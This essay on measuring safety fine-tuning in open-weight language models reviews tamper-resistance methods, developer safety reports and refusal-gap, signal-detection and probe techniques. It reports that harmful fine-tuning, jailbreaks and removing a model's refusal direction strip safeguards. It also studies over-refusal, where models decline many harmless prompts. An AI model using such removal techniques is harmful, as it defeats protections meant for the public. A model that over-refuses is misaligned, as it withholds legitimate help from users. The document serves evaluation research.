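The first TAR checkpoint failed without any change to its weights, answering over 45% of the biology questions correctly. The second suppressed the hazardous knowledge in every format that Qi and colleagues tried, and its failures under further training don't refute that result. The stronger objections to releasing it are that it often couldn't answer harmless biology questions or solve school maths problems, and that it complied with more harmful requests of other kinds.

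How much each claim matters depends on the risk. If the concern is a person who downloads a model and runs it unchanged, its behaviour at release is the right thing to measure. But anyone can modify an open-weight model, so good behaviour at release is weak evidence of what a determined, skilled person could do with it.

### The case for narrower claims

Qi and colleagues suggest that such safeguards can still be useful, and compare them to burglary-resistant safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. It can still be opened, but the rating is useful to a buyer because it states the conditions under which the safe will hold. A safeguard could similarly come with a claim that it withstands a particular kind and amount of further training. For example, it might keep developers from accidentally weakening a model's refusals when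 they adapt it to a harmless task.

Results from Hossain and colleagues, who score harmfulness from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, give some support to this idea. After fine-tuning on harmless data, a Llama 3 model protected by a method called CRL averaged 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the unprotected model, so CRL gave some protection against accidents. It gave almost none against misuse, since both models averaged 0.85 after deliberately harmful training.

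The researchers also tried a weaker test, a short training run in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. Booster, another protective method, reduced the score for Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 after they tuned its settings against this kind of training. For the base version of Llama 3 8B, it reduced the score only from 0.56 to 0.41. With full-strength harmful training, every protected model in this comparison scored at least 0.82. A later paper, *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* (2026), reports that defences of this kind are also weak under tests simpler than further training.

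Even a narrow claim about a safeguard has to include any loss in the model's performance. In the same experiments, tuning Booster's settings reduced the drop in Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score from 14 points to 8. A developer might accept an 8-point loss for protection against accidental damage, but would need to know about it before choosing the safeguard.

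## Safety results reported for released models

Independent researchers seldom retest a safety result as thoroughly as Qi and colleagues retested TAR, so readers usually have to rely on the developer's own report. In 2024 there was often no such report. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues looked for published results for 24 prominent models on five safety benchmarks. Their table lists full results for 17 of the 120 combinations, and only one of those was for an open-weight model. Three reports from late 2026 give far more detail, and all three measure responses to harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

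### The NVIDIA and Microsoft guidance

In October 2026, NVIDIA and Microsoft published joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the guidance sorts the risks into five categories (cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias) and 30 narrower types.

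The guidance introduced in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) advises companies to verify a model's identity before assessing its behaviour. A company should use a cryptographic signature to confirm that it has the file the developer published, and record the model's integrity as an open risk if there is no signature. Tests of behaviour can't replace this check, because someone may have changed the model since the developer tested it. NVIDIA and Microsoft warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without hurting its performance on tasks. Scovetta adds that a company needs to work out what evidence its own use of the model requires.

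A report on safety fine-tuning should therefore identify the exact file before training and the exact file after it.

### Scale AI and the Nemotron models

Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes extra safety training for two open-weight NVIDIA models, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (30 billion parameters) and Nemotron 3.5 Bolt (74 billion). Scale AI, which sells training data, tests and model training, chose four risk areas where open models scored poorly or no public test existed: misuse, profiling of people, wasteful output and users' overreliance on answers.

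For misuse, Scale AI used FORTRESS, its own benchmark on weapons, political violence and crime. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, which has 500 expert-written prompts, each with four to seven yes/no questions about the response. According to Scale AI's public ranking page, *Fortress*, three language models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, answer the questions, and the risk score is the average percentage that get a majority "yes". This is not a harmful-compliance rate, because a score of 20 could mean that a fifth of the responses were harmful in every respect or that all of them were slightly harmful. A fourth model counts refusals of 500 harmless prompts on similar topics.

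Scale AI began with SFT on dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts. It then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. With thinking on (the model reasons in writing before it answers), SFT cut Lightning's risk score from 25.8 to 20.8 without adding refusals. Preference optimisation cut it further to 15.3, but over-refusal rose from 8.0% to 12.5%. If both rates come from 500 prompts, an unpaired 95% interval for that rise runs from about 0.8 to 8.2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The drop in risk after SFT is therefore better evidence of improved judgement than the later drop, which came with more refusals.

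The two FORTRESS scores don't measure whether a model's answers are useful. A model that answered every prompt with a single letter would probably score close to zero on both, since a letter contains neither harmful help nor a refusal. Lightning's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, did not drop, but those questions are multiple choice, so a model could answer them correctly with single letters. Nothing in the results suggests that Lightning had this problem, and a count of useful answers to the harmless prompts would rule it out.

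The profiling result is stronger. Scale AI wrote 260 requests to sort people by traits that the model has to guess, such as religion or national origin, and gave each one a lawful twin with the profiling removed. It trained Bolt by reinforcement learning, with thinking off:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling requests declined | 8% | 59% |
| Lawful twins completed | 99.8% | 99.8% |

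Bolt's refusal gap grew by about 51 points, and none of the increase came from refusing everything. Bolt also declined 54% of profiling requests in tenant screening and enforcement, neither of which appeared in the training data. The training took 27 GPU-hours and cost about $186.

Bolt still failed to decline 41% of the requests, and it may have learned to react to certain words rather than to profiling. If removing the profiling also removes every mention of religion or nationality, a model that refuses whenever it sees those words would pass both halves of the test. The test includes legitimate tasks that look like profiling, but the published example, ranking candidates by exam score, mentions no such trait. A lawful request that mentions one, such as checking past hiring decisions for discrimination, would be a harder control.

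For wasteful output, Bolt went from ignoring 47% of planted instructions designed to waste tokens to ignoring 93%. The headline figures for overreliance measure the effect of the thinking setting rather than of training. Lightning pointed out a missing fact 86% of the time with thinking on and 37% with it off.

### Multiverse Computing and the refusal of part of a topic

In *Safety for Whom?*, a study from the company Multiverse Computing, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train Qwen3-8B to refuse only some political requests. A public-sector assistant, for instance, might have to refuse to write propaganda but still explain how an election works. The researchers do not claim that the trained model is ready for deployment.

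The researchers generated about 40,000 requests for manipulative political content and had Qwen3-8B itself write the refusals, with an added instruction to refuse. They used the WildGuard classifier to check that each response was a refusal. After one attempt, 19.88% of the prompts had no acceptable refusal. Dropping these prompts might have removed the hardest examples from the training data, so the researchers tried again with stronger instructions, which left 0.20% without an acceptable refusal.

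Training on these refusals greatly improved the model's results on harmful prompts. After four passes through the data, the model refused 84.75% of new manipulative requests, up from 9.47%. Llama Guard 3 labelled 0.14% of its responses to three general benchmarks unsafe, down from 26.26%. But the model also refused 74% of the safe XSTest prompts, up from 2%, an increase that tests on harmful prompts alone would not show.

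López-Ávila and colleagues then added harmless examples. To test the result, they wrote 1,539 pairs of political prompts, each with a harmful request and a benign one about the same event or institution. The table shows averages over two training runs of 12 passes each.

| Training data | Harmful halves refused | Benign halves refused | Refusal gap (points) | Unsafe responses, general benchmarks | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
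|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 95.6% | 63.6% | 32 | 0.2% | 70.0% |
| Refusals and general answers | 89.8% | 31.0% | 59 | 20.6% | 3.0% |
| Refusals, general answers and benign political prompts | 87.4% | 1.8% | 86 | 19.0% | 9.0% |

The rows differ in some other details, such as who wrote the general answers, so they don't isolate the effect of one ingredient. The result was similar in a cleaner comparison after four passes. Adding the benign political prompts cut refusals of the benign halves from 32.94% to 4.16%, but refusals of the harmful halves only from 91.88% to 87.72%.

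Within politics, the gain over the original model is probably large. The baseline figures don't cover the pairs, but the original model refused only 13.18% of the prompts the researchers used to build them, so its refusal gap was probably no more than about 13 points. Outside politics, most of the apparent gain disappeared once the model stopped refusing so many harmless prompts. The unsafe rate in the last row is 19.0%, compared with 26.26% before training.

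The pairs may also be easier than they look. In both published examples, the benign half is a question and the harmful half is an instruction to argue for a position. If most pairs follow this pattern, a model could score well by answering questions and refusing instructions. Adding requests for neutral summaries, phrased as instructions, would show whether a model is doing this.

The harmful prompt in one pair asks the model to condemn how Australia's border force enforced refugee policy, which many people would consider ordinary political opinion. López-Ávila and colleagues accept this and say that where to draw the boundary is a choice for each deployment, so another developer could count the same refusals as errors.

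### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that covers 56 models and involves no training. The benchmarking company combined versions of four public tests, including FORTRESS and the over-refusal test OR-Bench, with a new test of whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. The index is limited to harms that nearly everyone condemns, which excludes bias and manipulation, so it can't be used to check Scale AI's profiling result or Multiverse Computing's work on persuasion.

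The score is a mean of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. If this is an ordinary weighted average, then

$$I = w\,R_{\text{harmful}} + (1-w)\,C_{\text{benign}}$$

where $C_{\text{benign}}$ is the share of harmless requests that the model answers and $w$ is more than one half. With equal weights, and if every response is either a refusal or an answer, $I$ would be $(1+G)/2$, which is the refusal gap on another scale. Extra weight on refusals can change the verdict. Suppose that $w$ is 0.7 and that training adds 5 points to refusals of harmful requests but takes 10 points off answers to harmless ones. The index rises by half a point while the refusal gap shrinks by 5. A company worried about weapons might accept that trade, but it would need to see both rates to know it was making one.

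### What the three reports state

In the table, "not stated" means the report gives no information on a point, and "not done" means the report says nobody did the work. A dash means the table makes no claim either way.

| | Nemotron | Qwen3-8B | Safety index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the starting model | Yes, for misuse, profiling and wasteful output | Yes, but no baseline figure for the pairs | No, it compares finished models |
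| Matched benign prompts | 500 in FORTRESS and a twin for each profiling request | 1,539 pairs | Harmless requests about the same types of harm |
| Untrained formats | — | Multiple choice and other constrained formats: not stated | No training |
| Separation of training and test data | Two profiling areas kept out of training | Separate files; full search for near-copies not done | No training; four of the five tests are public |
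| Human checks | Experts wrote the FORTRESS prompts and scoring questions | Spot checks by a researcher; study with several independent readers not done | — |
| Uncertainty | Margin of error mentioned for instruction following | Two seeds for three data mixtures; confidence intervals not done | — |

López-Ávila and colleagues disclose more weaknesses than most developers, and a reader who only counted gaps in the table would rate them lower for this openness. They also disclose that their training scripts don't fix the version of Qwen3-8B, so someone repeating the work could start from a different file. Under the NVIDIA and Microsoft guidance, that would be a question of provenance.

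### Who made the test

Scale AI wrote the safety training data, trained the models and made the misuse and profiling tests. It also sells this kind of training, according to its *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026), so it benefits if the tests show a large improvement.

This arrangement can inflate a score even if everyone involved is honest. Scale AI's red team, the staff who write adversarial prompts, built the safety training data and is also credited on FORTRESS. Lightning may have learned how these people phrase dangerous requests, much as Fomin's classifiers learned to recognise a dataset. However, FORTRESS dates from June 2025, so Scale AI can't have designed it to favour this training, and the judges are other companies' models. The profiling test is more open to this problem because Scale AI built it for this project. Running both versions of Lightning on benchmarks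 that Scale AI didn't build would be an inexpensive check.

Multiverse Computing generated its political test prompts with the same software as its training prompts, although it used an earlier version for the prompts behind the 1,539 pairs. It used WildGuard both to select the training refusals and to judge refusals in the tests, so training could have favoured the kind of refusal that WildGuard detects. The 74% over-refusal appeared on XSTest, which came from outside the company.

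Artificial Analysis didn't train any of the models it ranks, but it launched the index alongside a list of risks that it developed with NVIDIA and Microsoft, with support from Scale AI and others. Its partners, several of which build models themselves, helped to identify the harms to cover. This doesn't show that the index is biased, and companies that deploy models know which harms worry their customers. But their involvement means that a good FORTRESS score in the index would not independently confirm a good FORTRESS score from Scale AI.

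### Rankings and before-and-after comparisons

A ranking compares finished models. If model $m$ scored $B_m$ before safety training and the training changed its score by $\Delta_m$, the difference between two models is

$$S_1 - S_2 = (B_1 - B_2) + (\Delta_1 - \Delta_2)$$

A safety ranking of released models shows only the combined effect of the base model and its safety training. A model can come first because it started from a better base, even if its safety training achieved nothing.

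In Lightning's results, for example, training cut the risk score from 56.4 to 38.1 with thinking off. With thinking on, the untrained model scored 25.8. A ranking would therefore place the untrained model with thinking on well above the trained model with thinking off, although training helped in both settings.

Scale AI also correctly notes that Lightning's final score of 15.3 beats many leading models on the public FORTRESS ranking. The score would put it around 26th of more than 90 entries, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, which the Scale AI page lists at 15.60 ± 1.92. With that margin, their order means very little. The page also describes a mix of public and private prompts, while the Nemotron report mentions 500 prompts, so the two scores may not come from the same set.

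Provider filters complicate such rankings further. On FORTRESS, a harmful prompt that a provider's filter blocks gets a risk score of zero, and a harmless prompt that the filter blocks doesn't count as a refusal. A service that blocked everything would have perfect scores on both measures. Downloaded models have no provider filter, so this rule can only favour models served behind one. Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers but tests proprietary ones through their developers' services. This is a sensible way to estimate what a motivated user could get from each product, but it doesn't compare the models' safety training. The separate index for open-weight models comes closer to doing that.

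Reports like these still provide evidence that small experiments can't. Most of the controlled experiments on refusal data used models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and one kind of training at a time. Scale AI's results show that a sequence of methods can reduce risk in larger models that companies may deploy, and how much over-refusal and computing time this adds. They don't show which data or method was responsible, because the later stages changed several things at once. The index shows how dozens of models behave under one procedure, which helps a buyer choose between them. To measure the effect of fine-tuning on one of them, Artificial Analysis would also have to test the checkpoint the developer started from.

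## A test design that separates real gains from artefacts

Comparing a tuned model with the checkpoint it started from shows that a safety score changed, but not why. A developer can find out more by training two extra models on parts of the same data and testing every model, including the starting checkpoint, in the same way.

The aim of such an experiment is construct validity, a concept from psychological testing that describes how well a score supports the claim based on it. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity. They advise developers to measure "the phenomenon and only the phenomenon". For instance, if a test requires a strict output format, they recommend testing separately whether the model can follow that format.

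A test of safety fine-tuning should measure a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones and respond accordingly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two requirements that apply here. Convergent validity means that different tests of the same ability should broadly agree, so a real gain should appear in more than one answer format. Discriminant validity means that a test should separate that ability from others, so a safety score shouldn't rise just because a model has started refusing everything or answering with single letters.

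### Four models from one checkpoint

The developer starts from one checkpoint and trains three models with the same settings:

| Model | Benign examples in the trained format | Refusal examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | No |
| Format control | Yes | No |
| Refusals only | No | Yes |
| Refusals and benign examples | Yes | Yes |

The training data for the format control contains harmless questions answered in the trained format and no refusals. The last model should use the same benign examples as the format control and the same refusals as the refusals-only model. The four models cover every combination of benign examples and refusals, so the developer can measure the effect of each with and without the other.

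If the model trained on both ingredients looks safer than the original, each comparison below can rule out one alternative explanation.

| Comparison | Result that supports a real gain | Explanation ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Format control and original | Little change in the refusal gap | Learning the format caused the gain |
| Final model and format control | A larger gap in the final model | The benign examples caused the gain by themselves |
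| Final model and refusals-only model | Far fewer benign refusals in the final model | Refusal examples alone would have done as well |
| Harmful and benign prompts, final model | Refusals mostly on the harmful prompts | The model refuses everything |
| Trained and untrained formats, final model | A gain over the original in both | The model learned a habit for one format |
| Usable answers, final model and original | No drop on benign prompts | The model has lost the ability to answer |

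The format control is worth including because Vishnubhotla and colleagues raised one Qwen model's measured harm rate by 22 points using only school science questions. There is also good evidence for the benign examples, which sharply reduced over-refusal in two of López-Ávila and colleagues' training mixtures. Chen and colleagues' pilot had a model trained only on refusals and one trained on refusals and benign examples, but no format control.

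The amount of training is harder to equalise. If the developer has 210 refusals and 210 benign examples, the final model trains on twice as many examples per pass as the format control or the refusals-only model. After the same number of passes, the models have trained on each of their examples equally often, but the final model has had twice as many weight updates. The developer can also save extra checkpoints and compare the models after the same number of updates. If the two comparisons give different results, the amount of training is part of the explanation.

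### Prompts, formats and labels

Each test item needs four versions: a harmful request and a matching benign one, each in the trained format and in an untrained one. The benign version in the trained format is the same-format control. It keeps the layout and topic but removes the harm, so a model that refuses it is reacting to something other than harm. In a multiple-choice test, the benign version needs at least one acceptable option. If the tester offers an option to refuse, all four versions should include it.

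*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how to write closely matched controls. The study covers two kinds of refusal, one for unsafe requests and one for questions the model can't answer for lack of knowledge. Each of the 213 test items contains an unsafe request, an unanswerable one, and a benign control for each of the two. For example, the versions of a request for a phone number share a sentence structure but name different people or organisations. Each control had to start the same way as the original request, keep its key terms and share much of its wording.

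Their last filter, however, would make gains impossible to measure. They kept an item only if all six models in the study refused both problem requests and answered both controls. This makes sense for studying what happens inside a model when it refuses, but on the surviving items every model has a refusal gap of 100 points before and after tuning, so the measured gain has to be zero. A tester can remove unclear prompts, but shouldn't select prompts by how the tested models respond.

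A judge, validated on outputs from all four models, then labels each response as a refusal, a safe answer, harmful help or unusable output. Safe answers include ordinary answers to benign prompts and harmless responses to harmful prompts. The tester also needs a rule for clarifying questions, which made up roughly a third of all responses in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026). That study gave them their own label.

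Gupta and Tanwisuth gave their automated judge only the responses. One person checked 105 of its labels and agreed with 68.6%, with most disagreements over safe help. A judge in the four-model test should be given the prompt too, because the response alone is often not enough to determine whether it is harmful.

Each model responds to 200 harmful prompts and their 200 benign twins in two formats, giving 800 responses. Training each of the three tuned models with three seeds makes ten models, including the original, so the whole experiment needs only 8,000 responses. That is enough to compute paired intervals for the main comparisons, provided that the test prompts come from different sources than the training data.

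### Calculating the gain

The gain in a format $f$ is the tuned model's refusal gap minus the original's:

$$\text{Gain}_f = G_{\text{tuned},f} - G_{\text{original},f}$$

In an invented example, models A and B are tuned from the same original model, which refuses 60% of harmful prompts and 5% of benign ones in both formats.

| Model and format | Harmful prompts refused | Benign prompts refused | Refusal gap (points) | Gain (points) |
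|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, both formats | 60% | 5% | 55 | – |
| Model A, trained format | 98% | 70% | 28 | −27 |
| Model A, untrained format | 62% | 6% | 56 | +1 |
| Model B, trained format | 96% | 8% | 88 | +33 |
| Model B, untrained format | 88% | 7% | 81 | +26 |

A test with only harmful prompts in the trained format would rank Model A first, because it refused 98% of them and Model B refused 96%. But Model A's refusal rate rose by 65 percentage points on benign prompts and 38 on harmful ones, so it got worse at telling the two apart. In the untrained format, it behaved almost exactly like the original model. Model B kept most of its gain in the untrained format.

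One might expect these results if A were the refusals-only model and B had also trained on benign examples. The format control would then help explain B's gain. If the control had a gap of 60 points in the trained format, 5 of B's 33 points could have come from the benign examples alone, and adding the refusals would account for the other 28.

Beyer and colleagues argue that researchers should always test safety and over-refusal together, and note that few papers on defences do so thoroughly. Son and colleagues did, and one of their models closely resembles Model A. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on safety refusals and on refusals of questions it couldn't answer, in both orders:

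| Model | AdvBench refused | XSTest unsafe refused | XSTest safe refused | Gap on XSTest (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.35% | 100% | 26.4% | 73.6 |
| Safety first, then knowledge | 95.38% | 100% | 74.8% | 25.2 |
| Knowledge first, then safety | 69.42% | 100% | 15.2% | 84.8 |

Judged on AdvBench alone, the safety-first model is well ahead. On XSTest, however, it loses 48.4 points, while the model trained in the other order gains 11.2. It also lost a good deal of ability, as its GSM8K accuracy fell from 65.5% to 35.31%. Son and colleagues rejected the safety-first model for these reasons.

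The choice of harmful prompts can change the sign of the gain. If AdvBench replaced the unsafe XSTest prompts, the safety-first model would have a gain of about +26 points instead of −48. The XSTest figure is more relevant to whether a model can tell similar prompts apart, because XSTest's safe prompts resemble its unsafe ones. The AdvBench figures also need some caution, because the original model refused only 21.35% of the prompts. That is surprisingly low, given that Marchenko Breneur and colleagues found that a smaller Llama model refused about 97% of AdvBench.

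### Better judgement or more willingness to refuse

Even a positive gain can occur without better judgement. Gupta and Tanwisuth separate the two with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Imagine that the model gives every prompt a suspicion score and refuses when the score passes a threshold. Harmful prompts tend to score higher than benign ones, but the two groups overlap. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the refusal rates determine the distance between the curves, $d'$, and the position of the threshold, $c$:

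$$d' = z(R_{\text{harmful}}) - z(R_{\text{benign}}), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(R_{\text{harmful}}) + z(R_{\text{benign}})\right]$$

Here $z$ converts a rate into the matching point on a standard bell curve. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a lower $c$ means a stronger tendency to refuse.

The original model in the invented example has a $d'$ of 1.90. If only its threshold moved, its refusal gap would be largest when it refused about 83% of harmful prompts and 17% of benign ones. That gap is 66 points, a gain of 11 points without any improvement in discrimination. Model B's gains are too large to be explained by a threshold shift alone, and its $d'$ rises to 3.16 in the trained format and 2.65 in the untrained one. For Model A in the trained format, $d'$ falls moderately, to 1.53, while $c$ drops from 0.70 to −1.29, so training mainly made it more likely to refuse.

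Gupta and Tanwisuth found that system messages have a similar effect. They tested 13 models with eight kinds of system message, some of which stressed answering and some refusing. Every model refused more readily under the messages that stressed refusal. More explicit instructions also made models refuse more readily, but average $d'$ rose only from 2.36 with vague instructions to 2.41 with the most explicit ones.

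With little extra work, a developer could therefore also test the original model with a system message that stresses safety. If the original then matches the tuned model's results, the training achieved little that an instruction couldn't. The training might still be worth doing for an open-weight release, since users can delete a system message more easily than they can retrain a model.

The calculation relies on the two bell curves, and one pair of refusal rates per model isn't enough to test that assumption. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% also make $z$ infinite, so Gupta and Tanwisuth apply a small correction to the counts. The refusal gap doesn't rely on the bell curves, which is a good reason to report it first and use $d'$ as a check.

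### Choosing the baseline

Models straight from pre-training already refuse some harmful requests, so not every refusal after safety training can be credited to that training. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, found that before safety training, Llama-3-8B refused 48.04% of harmful BeaverTails prompts, Qwen-2.5-7B 35.15% and Mistral-7B 15.63%.

*Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) compared three base models with their chat versions. On average, the base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, and the chat models refused 90% and 3%. The gap between the two rates therefore rose from 45 to 87 points, a gain of 42. Assuming that the base models refused nothing would more than double the apparent gain, to 87 points.

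These figures are rough because the judge looked for refusal phrases at the start of each response, and the harmless requests were not close matches for the harmful ones. Some base models may have learned to refuse from chatbot text in their pre-training data. That can't fully explain the refusals, because LLaMA 1, whose web data predates ChatGPT, refused about half of the harmful requests.

Base models are also very sensitive to the prompt. In a follow-up comment, one of the researchers reported that Pythia 12B, another base model, refused 13% of harmful requests with a plain prompt and 100% with a system message describing a helpful assistant. Many of the refusals with the system message were "incompetent refusals", in which a model claims that it doesn't understand or can't help. A developer could make the same training look like a large gain or no gain by choosing between these prompts.

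Pre-training can change the starting point for fine-tuning. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that, before any fine-tuning, an ordinary base model had a harmful-completion rate of 9.89%, while two base models whose pre-training included reflections on safety had rates of 2.92% and 1.01%.

The baseline should be the exact checkpoint the developer started from. If that is a released chat model, the gain measures what the new data added to earlier safety training, which the original developer may never have described. Starting from a base model avoids this problem, but a base model may repeat the user's message or write nonsense, so part of any change after tuning comes from learning to answer at all. The format control is then the more informative baseline, because it has learned to answer without seeing any refusals.

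### What the refusal gap misses

A model can become safer without refusing more. Suppose the original model refuses 60% of harmful prompts and helps with the other 40%. After training, it still refuses 60%, but gives safe alternatives to another 35% and harmful help on only 5%. If it refuses 5% of benign prompts and answers the rest, both before and after training, the gain calculated from refusal rates is zero, although harmful help has fallen by 35 percentage points.

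The four labels allow a second calculation that does count this improvement:

$$U = A_{\text{benign}} - C_{\text{harmful}}$$

where $A_{\text{benign}}$ is the share of benign prompts that get a usable answer and $C_{\text{harmful}}$ is the harmful-compliance rate. In this example, $U$ rises from 55 to 90 points. If every response is either a refusal or a full answer, $U$ equals the refusal gap. It is zero for a model that refuses everything, and also for one that refuses harmful prompts but returns a stray letter to benign ones, which would have a perfect refusal gap. The drawback is that $U$ depends on the judge's ability to tell harmful help from safe answers, which is often harder than recognising a refusal. Reporting both measures is safer than choosing one.

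A ceiling effect can hide a gain. The refusal gap can't exceed 100 points, so an original model with a gap of 55 can gain at most 45. Son and colleagues' original Llama model already refused every unsafe XSTest prompt, so no training could improve that figure. Small differences near the ceiling can also matter more than they seem. An increase in refusals from 98% to 99.5% is only 1.5 points, but it cuts failures from 20 per 1,000 harmful prompts to five. Evaluators need harder prompts, or many more of them, to show such a change.

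A company whose software accepts only the trained format may need a gain only in that format. Model A would still be a poor choice because it refuses 70% of benign prompts there. A developer releasing an open-weight model should test several untrained formats and report the results for each separately.

### What access to the weights adds

A tester who has the weights can record a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. Son and colleagues averaged the difference in activations between refused prompts and their benign controls to get a refusal direction, the typical internal change that goes with refusing. Because the prompts are closely matched, differences in topic and wording largely cancel out.

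Son and colleagues also controlled for training history. Released models learn to refuse unsafe requests and unanswerable questions at different stages, often from undisclosed data, so a difference between the two kinds of refusal might only reflect how the developer trained the model. They trained versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma on both kinds of refusal using one procedure, then compared them with the released versions. In all six models, the two refusal directions were similar, with a peak cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.79 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

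Training Llama only to decline questions it couldn't answer raised its refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 26.4% to 59.6%. If both kinds of refusal share an internal mechanism, strengthening one could easily strengthen the other. The refusal rates show that over-refusal increased, and the activations suggest a reason, which a further training experiment could test.

Changing a model's activations gives stronger evidence than observing them, but interpreting the results still requires benign prompts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes adding refusal directions to a model's activations at increasing strength. Refusals of harmful and benign prompts both rose, and the study measures how selective each direction is by the distance between the two curves, which is again the refusal gap, here applied to an internal change.

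Internal measurements can mislead in the same ways as behavioural ones. Probes, a common method, are simple classifiers of activations like the ones Fomin trained. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) built probes that were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the training datasets but often failed on other datasets. The accuracy of one probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 99.5% to 41.7% on AdvBench. When the researchers replaced the harmful content of prompts with harmless content but kept the sentence structure, probes still classed between 63% and 92% of the rewritten prompts as malicious.

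Matched prompts remove some of these shortcuts. Son and colleagues' probes distinguished unsafe requests from their benign controls with 82% to 86% accuracy. The models and prompts differed between the two studies, but this lower range is probably closer to what such probes can achieve when the wording provides few clues.

A model can contain information about harm that its refusals don't use. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3. The model's refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, but its score on moral judgement hardly changed. A probe might therefore detect a clear representation of harm in a model that never refuses. In a separate test on 42 matched pairs, OLMo-3's refusals depended mainly on a narrow harm signal rather than on its wider moral information. Llama's refusals seemed to draw on broader moral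 content, so a measure that works on one model family may not work on another.

Chance differences are a problem too. Yu and colleagues searched for refusal circuits, small sets of neurons that can produce refusals by themselves. Separate searches of the same checkpoint found circuits that overlapped by only 26%. A tester who ran one search before training and one after could easily mistake this variation for an effect of training, so the original checkpoint needs at least two searches. When isolated from the rest of the model, the circuits refused 100% of BeaverTails' harmful queries, but a circuit that refused everything would get the same score.

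A clearer internal separation between new harmful prompts and their benign twins, in both formats, would support Model B's behavioural result. The same finding for Model A would not make up for its poor behavioural result, because A would still refuse 70% of benign prompts in the trained format, where its gain would still be −27 points.
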